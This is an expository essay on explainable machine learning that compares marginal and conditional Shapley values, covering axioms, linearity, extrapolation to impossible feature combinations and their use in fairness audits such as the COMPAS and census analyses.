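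One can still object that this condition is too hard to meet. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises this objection for a related game, in which the value of a set of features is how well they predict the target over a whole dataset. In that game, a feature gets zero importance only if it is independent of the target and of all other features, so Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features.

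Restating other axioms for f gives mixed results. Demand monotonicity, for example, requires that if f never decreases as a feature increases, raising the feature's value should not lower its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi test this on f = 100x + y, where (x, y) is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The attributions for y are as follows.

| Explained input (x, y) | Prediction | Conditional value of y | Marginal value of y |
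|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | −7.9 | 0.3 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but y's conditional value falls by 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so observing y = 0 greatly raises the expected output. A reader who interpreted conditional values as effects would wrongly conclude that raising y lowers the output. This seems to me more serious for such a reader than credit for an unused feature, because the model does use y.

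Both methods violate the symmetry axiom when it is restated for f. The restated axiom requires equal attributions for two features that have equal values and that the model treats alike. Take f = x1 + x2 with independent features, where x1 is 2 in 90 percent of cases, x2 is 2 in 10 percent, and each is otherwise 1. At (2, 2), both methods give 0.1 to x1 and 0.9 to x2. Sundararajan and Najmi count such results as a failure. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean does more to explain why the output is unusual, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a deviation from the average. But their reply also means that nobody has to accept every axiom restated for f, so each needs its own defence. For the model dummy axiom, that defence is again the causal argument. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking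 which axioms one prefers.

### Whether conditional values break linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional values are not linear in the model, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the two models' separate attributions. This would be a serious defect, because many models are sums or averages of smaller ones, such as the trees in a random forest.

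Their example adds f2 = x to the earlier model f1 = y², with the same data and input (5, 5). They treat f1 as a function of y alone, so y gets all 22.5 points, and f2 as a function of x alone, so y gets nothing from it. For the sum of the two models, the prediction is 30 and the average is 3.5, and the two features split the difference of 26.5 equally, with 13.25 each. Linearity would require y to get 22.5 + 0 = 22.5 points for the sum, so they conclude that it fails.

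The first two games in the comparison have one player each, while the third has two. If both features are players in all three games, the conditional values add up exactly.

| Model | Players | Conditional x | Conditional y | Marginal x | Marginal y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² | y only | – | 22.5 | – | 22.5 |
| y² | x and y | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| x | x only | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| x | x and y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
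| y² + x | x and y | 13.25 | 13.25 | 4 | 22.5 |

For y, 11.25 + 2 = 13.25. The same holds for any models and data, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, and Shapley's formula is a weighted sum of values of v. So conditional values are linear in f for any fixed set of features.

Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity in the diabetes data too, for an ensemble of two small trees. Averaging over near matches instead of exact ones is also linear in f, so the likely cause is again that the set of players changes. A tree of depth two can use at most three features, and two such trees need not use the same ones.

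The example does show that conditional values depend on which features count as players, as Kumar and colleagues found when they added a copy of a feature. The marginal values in the table avoid this problem because adding a feature that the model ignores leaves every other marginal value unchanged. One can therefore explain each tree using only its own features and add up the results. This is convenient, but it follows from the model dummy axiom and is not a separate argument for marginal values.

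### Experiments that assume the answer

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments to show that the marginal expectation is the better choice. They used linear models, for which they took the true attribution of feature j to be

b_j (x_j − mean of x_j).

These terms add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They simulated Gaussian data with 3 or 10 features and set the coefficients of one of the 3 features, or three of the 10, to zero. In each of 1,000 runs with 3 features, they drew new coefficients, a new covariance matrix and a new input to explain. They calculated marginal values with the SHAP software and conditional values with shapr, which implements the Norwegian group's methods.

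Another experiment used 10,299 records of human activity from smartphone sensors, with 561 features each. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three, and explained one prediction. They had to estimate the conditional distributions, which they did by giving more weight to records similar to the one being explained. In both the simulations and the sensor data, the marginal values were closer than the conditional values to what the researchers took to be the true values. In the simulations, the marginal values were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

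The design guarantees this outcome. In a linear model, b_j (x_j − mean of x_j) is the marginal Shapley value by definition, so the marginal method could differ from the "truth" only through sampling error. The conditional method would show errors even if it were calculated perfectly. In the earlier example with coefficients 2 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the exact conditional values at (1, 1) are 1.2 and 0.8, and this scoring would count each as wrong by 0.8. The Norwegian experiments took conditional values as the truth, so their design favored the conditional method in the same way.

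The experiments add no evidence that each feature in a linear model should be credited with its own term. That intuition is sensible, since each term contains only one feature, and it could support the choice of target, but it is the point in dispute. The experiments do show that SHAP recovers marginal values fairly precisely from 1,000 rows. The sensor experiment is weaker evidence of how far apart the two definitions are, because its conditional errors also include the error in estimating the conditional distributions.

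### Whether indirect influence should count

The axioms and experiments reflect a disagreement about what influence means, which Kumar and colleagues call the indirect influence debate. They consider a feature that has no effect on the output when changed alone but is statistically related to one that does. One could rewrite the model without the first feature and get the same predictions, which suggests that the feature is not really an input. Yet it may be a proxy for something the model does use.

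In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk, Friedler and colleagues (2016) want such influence counted so that they can check whether attributes such as race or gender unduly affect decisions through other, related features. Kumar and colleagues connect this aim to redlining, in which a lender discriminates by neighbourhood instead of by race. They point out that conditional values suit this aim because they give a feature credit for helping to predict the features the model uses. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, regard credit for an irrelevant feature as a paradox to avoid.

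The gender experiment by Datta and colleagues supports both positions. After they removed gender from the inputs, its measured influence was zero, which correctly describes what the classifier uses. But the classifier's output was still about as correlated with gender as before, which matters to someone worried about unequal outcomes. Raskutti and colleagues show that fairness criteria divide along similar lines. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, and a model can fail this test without using the attribute. Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions, concerns whether the function responds to the attribute in the scheme of Raskutti and colleagues. A marginal value of zero for gender is therefore relevant to individual fairness but doesn't show whether the model satisfies demographic parity.

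Indirect influence can be counted without conditional values. Datta and colleagues warned that leaving protected attributes out of a classifier does not prevent discrimination, and they proposed randomizing each input and measuring the change in the gap between groups. In the income data, marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than sex itself did. The method is meant to find the inputs through which a disparity arises, and it does not require crediting a feature that the classifier ignores.

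In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the version that draws every unknown feature separately, which suggests that people may find explanations that are true to the model easier to follow. A clear explanation can still answer the wrong question, though, and this version also breaks the links among the unknown features, which the causal argument requires keeping.

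The causal argument has not ended the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from February 2026, sets marginal values aside without discussing the case for them. Kumar and colleagues see no satisfactory solution for either side. Conditional values require a model of how the features are related and a decision about which features to include. Marginal values require neither, but they involve running the model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

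## Running the model on combinations of features that do not occur

Suppose an insurer's model uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. To explain its prediction for a 12-year-old, the marginal method keeps the age and copies the licence entry from a background row. If that row belongs to a 40-year-old driver, the model is run on a 12-year-old with a driving licence. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, warned about this problem in methods that shuffle or overwrite columns of a dataset. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, for example, such methods can run it on pregnant men. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that drawing each unknown feature from a separate row makes the problem worse.

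The effect is easy to see in images. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) kept a coalition of pixels from a handwritten digit and filled in the others from randomly chosen digits. The results were jumbles of two digits, unlike anything in the training data. In explanations of a neural network's predictions for handwritten digits, the conditional values clearly traced the pen strokes and a few informative regions beside them, while the marginal values were fainter and more scattered.

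A tidy picture does not prove that an explanation is accurate, since a network may really respond to scattered pixels. But Frye and colleagues also measured how much pixels added to coalitions of different sizes. Under the marginal method, almost all the attribution came from very large coalitions, where few pixels remained to replace. With smaller coalitions, the network could not interpret the spliced images.

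### Why the model's output is arbitrary there

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training cases. Two models that give the same outputs for those cases have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. If the training data contains no 12-year-old drivers, the prediction for one therefore depends on incidental details of the training setup, such as the type of model and its random starting point.

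Hooker and Mentch demonstrated these side effects with simulated data. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and a second feature, x2, had no effect but was strongly correlated with x1. A random forest mostly ignored x2 where there were data. In the empty region where x1 is high and x2 is low, some trees used the average outcome of the nearest cases with high x1, and others used that of the nearest cases with low x2, so the forest's output there depended on x2. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, whose outputs varied much more in regions far from the data than in regions close to it.

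A larger simulation measured permutation importance, the increase in a model's error after shuffling one column. Five of the ten features had the same true coefficient, and two of those five were correlated with each other. In forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Permutation importance isn't a Shapley value, but shuffling one column creates the same kind of row as the marginal method does when all features but one are known.

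Linear models ranked the features correctly in this simulation. They also have to extrapolate, but they do so along the same straight line that fits the data. This protection disappears once the model contains interactions. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a well-known dataset of 506 Boston house values, which average about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). A regression that included products of pairs of features predicted the values of new houses well. For one house with a predicted value of 6, however, SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448. The prediction is only about 16.5 below the average, so the other features together must have received about −464. One of the predictions used to calculate the property-tax attribution was close to −1,000.

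In the same analysis, extrapolation had little effect for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. This makes sense for the forest, which averages outcomes from its training cases and so cannot predict a value outside their range, as a model that multiplies two features can.

Extrapolation can change the sign of an attribution. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) considers a feature x1 that follows a bell curve around zero and a second feature x2 that is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is x1 when x1 is negative and 3 × x1 when x1 is positive. A regression can fit this as f = x1 + 2 × x1 × x2, which extends both slopes in straight lines. A decision tree that splits on x2 first can give the same outputs for all real cases, but its output stays flat outside the range of those cases. For the impossible input x1 = −2 and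 x2 = 1, the regression returns −6 and the tree returns 0. The table shows how this affects the explanation of a real case with x1 = −2 and x2 = 0.

| | Regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither known) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| v(x1 known) | −4.00 | −1.00 |
| v(x2 known) | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| v(both known) | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Marginal value of x1 | −3.40 | −1.70 |
| Marginal value of x2 | 0.60 | −1.10 |

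The two models make the same prediction for every case that can occur, yet x2 raises the output in one explanation and lowers it in the other. A tree that never splits on x2 could make the same predictions, and x2 would then get a value of zero.

### Explaining why a case is an outlier

To test whether marginal explanations can be wrong, Frye and colleagues generated data for which they knew the right answer. The data had 10,000 points with 20 features each, and each point had a hidden value of 0 or 1. For 99 percent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of this hidden value, so they were all close to 0 or all close to 1. The other 1 percent were outliers because their first five features were readings of the opposite value, which broke the usual correlation.

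The researchers created one dataset for each of eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. They trained an isolation forest on each dataset. An isolation forest flags a point as an outlier if it takes few random splits to separate it from the rest. All eight forests classified every point correctly. The researchers knew the distributions that generated the data and could sample from them directly for both methods, so a poor estimate of the conditional distribution could not have affected the comparison.

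An explanation counted as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. In one marginal explanation, feature 7, which was normal, received a larger attribution than features 2, 4 and 5.

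For example, suppose an outlier's first five features are close to 1 and its other 15 are close to 0, and only features 6 to 12 are known. All seven are close to 0, which is normal. The marginal method fills in the other 13 from random rows. In about half of these rows the features are close to 1, so the combined row has seven features near 0 and 13 near 1, which makes it an outlier too. The forest's score therefore rises before any of the five features responsible is known, and ordinary features get credit for the rise. The conditional method would fill in values close to 0 almost every time, so the score would stay low until one of the first five features became known.

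The errors come more from the comparison than from uncontrolled behaviour of the model away from the data, to which Frye and colleagues attribute them. An explanation of why a case is abnormal should compare it with normal cases, and splicing replaces many of these with abnormal ones. The forest's high scores for the spliced points are reasonable, because those points are unusual, and a model that extrapolated perfectly would have the same problem. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against marginal values for outlier detection, but weaker evidence about models that do other tasks.

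### Negative shares of a model's accuracy

Frye and colleagues also used Shapley values to summarize a model over a whole dataset. For each case, they explained the probability the model gave to the true class, then averaged each feature's attributions over all cases. These global values add up to the average probability given to the true class, minus a term for how common the classes are. Each one can naturally be read as the feature's share of the model's accuracy.

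They calculated global values for a neural network that used eight physical measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, to predict whether an animal was older than the median age. The network was right 78 percent of the time. The measurements include four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. Under the marginal method, one measurement had a large negative global value, as if it made the network less accurate, while the conditional values were positive.

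The researchers reproduced the problem in a small example with disease severity, treatment and death. In an illustration that follows their pattern, treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points, but the sickest patients are the most likely to be treated.

| Number of patients | Severe disease | Intensive treatment | Chance of death (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | no | no | 20 |
| 5 | no | yes | 10 |
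| 5 | yes | no | 90 |
| 45 | yes | yes | 80 |

Suppose a model predicts these chances exactly. Half of the patients receive treatment, so the marginal value of treatment for the predicted chance of death is −5 points for treated patients and +5 for untreated ones. But 73 percent of the treated patients die, because most of them have severe disease. For those who die, treatment lowers the probability the model gives to the true outcome by 5 points, and for the others it raises that probability by 5, so the average is −2.3 points. The same calculation for untreated patients, 27 percent of whom die, also gives −2.3. The global marginal values are −2.3 for treatment and 21.7 for severity, compared with conditional values of 5.4 and 14.0.

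A reader who took −2.3 as a share of accuracy might remove treatment from the model, which would make its predictions slightly worse. Yet the individual attributions correctly show that the model predicts a lower risk for treated patients. Frye and colleagues blame the negative values on giving too much weight to rare combinations, such as treated patients with mild disease. Such patients do exist in this example, and the model predicts their risk correctly, so a negative value can arise without bad extrapolation. The mistake is to treat the average of marginal attributions as a measure of accuracy when features are correlated.

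### An explanation that fits any behaviour on real cases

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what someone can learn about a model from a single explanation. They start with a set of functions that the model might be and keep those that make the observed prediction for the explained input. They then keep only the functions that would get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels on points drawn from the data.

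In one of their examples, two features are always equal, so all real cases lie on the diagonal of a square. A grid divides the square into cells. The model's output is constant within each cell, lies between −1 and 1, and averages zero over the real cases. The table below shows such a model on a three-by-three grid. The input being explained is in the middle cell, where the prediction is 0.6.

| | x2 low | x2 middle | x2 high |
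|---|---|---|---|
| x1 low | a | 0 | any value |
| x1 middle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| x1 high | any value | 0 | b |

When only x1 is known, the marginal method averages the middle row and gets 0.8. When only x2 is known, it averages the middle column and gets 0.2. The marginal values are therefore 0.6 for x1 and 0 for x2. They depend only on the prediction itself and the four cells above, below and beside the middle one, and no real case falls in any of those four cells. Swapping the 0.9s and the 0s would reverse the two values without changing the prediction for any real case.

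The model's outputs for the other real cases are a and b. They must add up to −0.6 for the average to be zero, but they could be −0.6 and 0, or 0.4 and −1, and the explanation would be the same. Someone who already knew the prediction would therefore learn nothing from the marginal values about how the model treats other real cases. Günther and colleagues proved this for a grid of any size.

The proof requires that the output in one cell not limit the output in the next. If the model changes smoothly, its behaviour just off the diagonal gives some information about its behaviour on the diagonal. Explanations can also be uninformative when data are not sparse. Günther and colleagues proved that marginal values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth even when the data fill the whole space, but informative for trees of limited depth if the test of complexity uses enough points.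 Conditional values would not help in the diagonal example, because they would be 0.3 for each feature in every model that predicts 0.6 here, so they would give no information beyond the prediction either.

### When these outputs are worth knowing

One defence of marginal values is that the model really does produce the strange outputs they draw on. The Boston regression does return −1,000 for certain inputs, and both sets of attributions in Rozenfeld's example correctly describe their own model. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned may not care much that some test cases, such as teenage grandmothers, are impossible. Once a model is in use, its behaviour on unusual inputs may also matter to users and regulators, because typing errors, changes in the population and deliberate attempts to fool the model can all produce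 such inputs.

This is a good reason to test a model on unusual inputs, but a weaker reason to include the results in the explanation of an ordinary case. The 448 points for property tax are an average over many altered houses, so they don't show which combinations the model handles badly or how likely those combinations are to occur. A direct test would show both. It also matters whether a combination is rare, like treatment for mild disease, or impossible, like a licence at age 12. Watson prefers conditional values when the aim is to validate a model without penalizing it for extrapolating badly.

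### How to detect the problem

The simplest check is to save the altered rows that the marginal method creates and the model's predictions for them. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted these predictions for the house with the attribution of 448 and found values far outside the range of house prices. They also compared the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling a column. A long tail that appears only after shuffling is a warning sign.

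A second check measures how far the altered rows are from real data. After putting all features on a common scale, we calculate the distance from each altered row to the nearest real case, and compare it with the distances between new real cases and their nearest neighbours in the training data. If most altered rows are much further away than new cases usually are, the explanation relies heavily on extrapolation. Distances become less reliable with many features, because even real cases are far apart. Plotting strongly correlated pairs of features can also help, as can counting the rows that break simple rules, such as those in which a child has a driving licence.

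Distance measures how much the model has to extrapolate, but not whether this affects the explanation. To check, one can retrain the model several times with different random seeds and compare the predictions for the altered rows. In Hooker and Mentch's experiment, this would have revealed the problem with the neural networks, whose predictions differed from one another away from the data. It might have missed the problem with the forests, because forests tend to extrapolate with the same bias each time.

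Another test is to repeat the calculation with plausible replacement values. When Borgonovo and colleagues did this for permutation importance in the Boston regression, the importance of a zoning feature fell from about 220 to 0.72. Some decrease is expected even without extrapolation, because plausible values are closer to the original ones, but a fall this large is hard to explain without it.

### Reducing extrapolation while keeping marginal values

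Rozenfeld treats extrapolation as a practical problem and reduces it by restricting the background data. The method, which Rozenfeld calls stratified, computes marginal Shapley values using only background cases that share a chosen feature with the input being explained.

Rozenfeld tested this on about 680,000 French car insurance policies, using a model that predicts how often a driver will make a claim. Two of its features are the driver's age and the bonus-malus score, which starts at 100 and falls towards 50 for drivers without claims. Most drivers over 35 have scores near 50, but 18-year-olds have not been driving long enough to get there, so background data drawn from all ages produce many combinations of a teenager's age with an experienced driver's score. Rozenfeld explained 50 policies for each age from 18 to 80, using only drivers of the same age as background data.

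The new attributions for the bonus-malus score were higher than the standard marginal values for older drivers and lower for younger ones. Attributions for most other features hardly changed. With the new values, the effect of the score also appeared to depend strongly on age, a pattern that was mostly obscured in the standard values. No correct answer is known for these data, so the test shows that the choice of background matters, but not that the new values are more accurate.

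Matching on age prevents age from receiving any credit, because every background driver has the same age as the driver being explained. The average prediction used as the starting point also varies with age, so attributions for a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old are not directly comparable. Rozenfeld restores a common starting point by assigning the difference to age, on the grounds that age affects the score and not the other way round. This requires causal knowledge that the marginal method was supposed to make unnecessary. Matching on age also doesn't prevent unlikely combinations of the remaining features.

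Watson likewise recommends choosing the comparison group to suit the question. To explain high scores from a model that imitates COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, Watson used 356 real defendants as the background. All were 33 or younger, had at least one earlier offence, and had a predicted risk in the lower half. The Shapley values then explain why one young defendant with a record scores higher than others. Although the defendants are real, mixing the features of two of them can still produce a combination that never occurs.

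Modelers can avoid some extrapolation by leaving out nearly duplicate features when they build the model. Rozenfeld left population density out of the insurance model because it was almost interchangeable with the area code. The model therefore can't receive contradictory values for the two.

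## What conditional values reveal: information, unused features and proxies

Conditional values avoid contradictory inputs because they average the model's outputs only over cases that occur. Two models that agree on all those cases therefore have the same conditional values, even if their formulas differ.

### Same predictions, same explanation

In the loan example, none of the six past borrowers has a debt in collections and no late payment. The lender's model predicts 20 for this combination. Suppose another model predicts 80 for it and agrees with the lender's model everywhere else. The attributions for the same applicant are as follows.

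| Prediction for a debt without a late payment | Marginal: late payment | Marginal: debt | Conditional: late payment | Conditional: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

When only the debt is known, the marginal method gives all six borrowers a debt, including three who have no late payment. Raising the model's prediction for those three altered rows from 20 to 80 raises v from 40 to 70, and the late payment loses all its credit, although the predictions for past borrowers stay the same. The conditional values do not change, because no real borrower has a debt without a late payment.

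Frye and colleagues describe a general way to build such pairs of models. Suppose one feature is an exact function of the others in every real case, so that x1 = g(x2, ..., xn). Replacing x1 with g(x2, ..., xn) in the formula for f gives a new model that does not contain x1 but has the same output for every real case. The marginal value of x1 is zero in the new model, while its conditional value is the same in both. They interpret conditional values as reflecting how much a model depends on the information in a feature, not whether its formula contains that feature.

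This is useful to someone who cares only about predictions for people like those in the data, but less useful if the population might change. If borrowers with a debt and no late payment start to apply, one model will predict a 20 percent chance of default for them and the other 80 percent, a difference the lender could not have foreseen from the conditional values for past borrowers.

### When the model is accurate

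Conditional values have a simple meaning if the model predicts perfectly, in the sense that f(x) = p(y | x), the true probability of the outcome y for cases with features x. The value function is then

v(S) = Σ p(x_rest | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_rest) = p(y | x_S),

where the sum runs over all values of the unknown features. The first factor is how common each set of unknown values is among cases that match on the known features, and the second is the probability of the outcome in those cases. Adding up the products gives the probability of the outcome among all matching cases. The model has dropped out of the result. A feature's added contribution is now the amount by which learning the feature changes the best available estimate of the outcome's probability.

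In the earlier example of disease severity, treatment and death, the conditional v for a treated patient with severe disease is 50 if nothing is known, 73 if only the treatment is known, 81 if only the severity is known, and 80 if both are. The 73 is the average prediction for treated patients. Because the model predicts every risk exactly, 73 is also the percentage of treated patients who die, so a hospital could obtain it by counting deaths without using the model. Treatment gets a conditional value of 11 and severity gets 19, compared with marginal values of −5 and 35. The 11 is positive because treated patients are usually sicker, so treatment helps to predict death even though it does not cause it.

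Conditional values are "true to the data" only to the extent that the model is. They are linear in the model, so the values for f are those for a perfect model plus those for the error, f(x) − p(y | x). A feature's conditional value can therefore differ from its value as a predictor if the feature carries information about the model's errors. If a model gives everyone the same prediction, for example, every feature gets a value of zero, even those that predict the outcome well.

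Frye and colleagues tested the result for accurate models on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. The forest was right for 82 percent of the people in the test set. They calculated conditional values by drawing other people from the test set who matched on the known features. This was practical only because there were few possible combinations of answers.

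They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions of features and, as in the abalone experiment, measured its accuracy as the average probability it gave to the correct answer. Using these accuracies as the value function, they calculated each feature's Shapley value, which is the average gain in accuracy from adding the feature to a model's inputs. These gains agreed with the global conditional values of the original forest, which was trained on all 10 features.

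This is good evidence that conditional values can approximate the results of retraining without the computation, which would mean training over a billion models for 30 features. It also helps explain why someone looking for genes that predict a drug's effects might prefer conditional values. But the test was easy, because with 10 yes-or-no features a forest can come close to the true frequencies and exact matches are easy to find. A less accurate model or poorly estimated conditional distributions would make the agreement worse.

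### The same predictions with and without sex

Frye and colleagues used about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census for a test involving a protected attribute, sex. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 85 percent of the time. A second network was equally accurate and agreed with the first on over 98.5 percent of cases. The global marginal value for sex was zero in the second network, but the conditional values were similar for the two networks.

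An auditor who saw only the marginal value might conclude that switching to the second network would change outcomes for women, even though almost all the predictions would stay the same. A developer could also use this gap to hide how a model treats a protected group.

Frye and colleagues conclude that models with the same behaviour on the data have the same gender bias. This is right if bias means a difference in outcomes between men and women, but not if it means responding to sex itself. The second network's marginal value for sex is zero, which suggests that it does not respond to sex.

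If sex helps to predict income in these data, it will have a nonzero conditional value in any accurate model, even one whose developers left sex out and never tried to replace it. So the conditional value also does not show that the second network depends on sex in some hidden way.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) contains a related theorem about explanations based on logical rules. If known facts about the features make one of them a proxy for a protected attribute, there are two decision processes that are equivalent given those facts, at least one of which is biased under a formal definition. So if bias depends on which features a rule mentions, the actual decisions can't always show whether a process is biased.

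### Features the model never receives

Calculating conditional Shapley values requires only each person's features and the model's prediction for that person. The values can therefore give credit to a feature that was never an input to the model, as they did to body mass index in the mortality model of Chen, Janizek and colleagues.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could show that a model's predictions depend indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded. But they point out that simpler methods, such as measuring correlations, can also identify substitutes for that feature.

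*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applied the idea to COMPAS risk scores. COMPAS does not use race as an input. It is also proprietary, so the researchers had its predictions but could not run it. They calculated conditional values by matching defendants on the known features, as in the loan example. The data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included their age, gender, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. The researchers coded a prediction as 1 if COMPAS placed the defendant in the top six of its ten risk bands and 0 otherwise.

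The conditional value of race was positive for every Black defendant, averaging 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, averaging −0.101. The averages must have opposite signs because any feature's conditional values average to zero over everyone in the data. The White average is larger in size only because there were fewer White defendants. The difference between the averages, about 17 percentage points in the chance of a high-risk prediction, is more informative than either average.

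COMPAS never receives race as an input, so these 17 points don't measure how much it "uses" race. The figure also depends on which features the researchers included, a problem Kumar and colleagues warn about in fairness audits generally. For example, if unemployment affected the predictions and was more common among Black defendants, adding it to the analysis could shift some of the credit away from race. Auditors who compare models should therefore use the same list of features for each.

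The method can also explain actual outcomes or prediction errors. Because Shapley values are linear, the value of race for the error (the outcome minus the prediction) is its value for the outcome minus its value for the prediction. This can help an auditor distinguish a model that reproduces a racial difference in recorded reoffending from one that exaggerates it, which the auditor can't do from the conditional values of the predictions alone.

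*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) compared eight explanation methods and found that only this matching method and the one by Frye and colleagues could credit a feature the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that such credit is controversial, but consider it essential for studying fairness. Otherwise, any model that leaves out a protected attribute would pass a fairness check, even if it used proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of proxies.

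### How an auditor could be misled

Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite mistake. An auditor could see a large conditional value for a prohibited feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. This is a serious objection to using conditional values to check whether a model uses a prohibited feature, but not to using them to find out whether predictions differ between groups.

Conditional values can also make a model's use of a protected attribute look smaller than it is. In the earlier hiring example, where the model recommended every man and nobody else, conditional values gave half of the credit for being male to lifting ability. Watson considers marginal values the most relevant for auditing. In Watson's analysis of COMPAS scores, prior offences and age seemed to dominate the conditional explanations, while marginal values calculated with a carefully chosen comparison group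 gave more evidence of racial bias.

A made-up example shows what each kind of value can detect. A lender has 100 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Of the 50 people in group A, 40 live in the north of a city and 10 in the south. In group B, the numbers are reversed. The lender considers three scoring models:

- **Neighbourhood model:** gives 80 points to people in the north and 40 to people in the south.
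- **Group model:** gives 80 points to group A and 40 to group B.
- **Adjusted model:** scores people by neighbourhood, but adds 24 points for group B.

The explained input is a member of group B who lives in the south.

| | Neighbourhood model | Group model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the explained input | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| Average score, group A | 72 | 80 | 72 |
| Average score, group B | 48 | 40 | 72 |
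| Marginal value of group | 0 | −20 | 12 |
| Marginal value of neighbourhood | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Conditional value of group | −6 | −14 | 2.4 |
| Conditional value of neighbourhood | −14 | −6 | −10.4 |

The marginal values show which features each model uses. But an auditor who checked only whether group's marginal value was zero would approve the neighbourhood model, which scores group B 24 points lower on average, and reject the adjusted model, which gives both groups the same average score. Group's marginal value in the neighbourhood model would be zero whether or not neighbourhood was related to group.

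The conditional value of −6 in the neighbourhood model shows that group carries information about the score. That value alone does not show whether the model uses group, because group also has a negative value in the group model. A marginal value of zero combined with a nonzero conditional value shows that the model ignores group but that its scores are related to group through other features. The marginal values of the other features show which ones the model uses, so the auditor can check whether any of them is a proxy for group. Here the only candidate is neighbourhood.

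Neither value measures the gap between the groups. In the adjusted model, the conditional value of group is 2.4 even though the two groups have the same average score. This value is the average of two changes in the expected score. Learning that the applicant belongs to group B leaves the expected score at 72 if nothing else is known, but raises it from 59.2 to 64 if the neighbourhood is already known. An auditor who wants the gap should compare the group averages directly.

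To find the source of the gap, the auditor can average the marginal values separately for each group. In the neighbourhood model, the average marginal value of neighbourhood is 12 for group A and −12 for group B, which accounts for the whole gap of 24 points. In the adjusted model, neighbourhood contributes the same 24 points, but the marginal values of group cancel them. Averaging by group explains the gap because each person's attributions add up to their score minus the overall average. Both this method and the conditional values of group require knowing everyone's group. Without that data, an auditor can see that a model uses neighbourhood but cannot tell whether neighbourhood is a proxy for group.

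### When both values are zero

A protected feature can have marginal and conditional values of zero for everyone even though predictions depend on it statistically. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is x1 squared, so it is either 1 or 4, and the model outputs x1. The protected feature's marginal value is zero because the model does not use it. Its conditional value is zero because the average output is zero in both groups.

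The groups differ in how spread out their scores are. If a lender accepts everyone with a score above 1.5, half of the people in one group get a loan and nobody in the other does. Averages of the scores can't reveal this difference.

One remedy is to explain the decision instead of the score. Overall, 25 percent of applicants get a loan, compared with 50 percent of those whose protected feature is 4. For an accepted applicant, the protected feature therefore has a conditional value of 12.5 percentage points, while its marginal value is still zero. Auditors should therefore explain the output that affects people, which is often a yes-or-no decision.

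### The comparison on US census tasks

Mougan and colleagues examine the attributions of every feature except the protected one. Their definition of equal treatment requires these attributions to have the same joint distribution in each group. To test this, they train a second classifier, called an inspector, to predict a person's group from the attributions. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

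If the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, because each prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a constant. But the predictions can have the same distribution even when the attributions don't, because differences in several attributions can cancel out. For example, in a model that predicted long commutes in California, the AUC for distinguishing Asian from Black residents was about 0.68 using the attributions but 0.50 using the predictions. A high AUC can also arise because the groups differ in a feature that is a legitimate reason for different predictions, so it does not prove discrimination.

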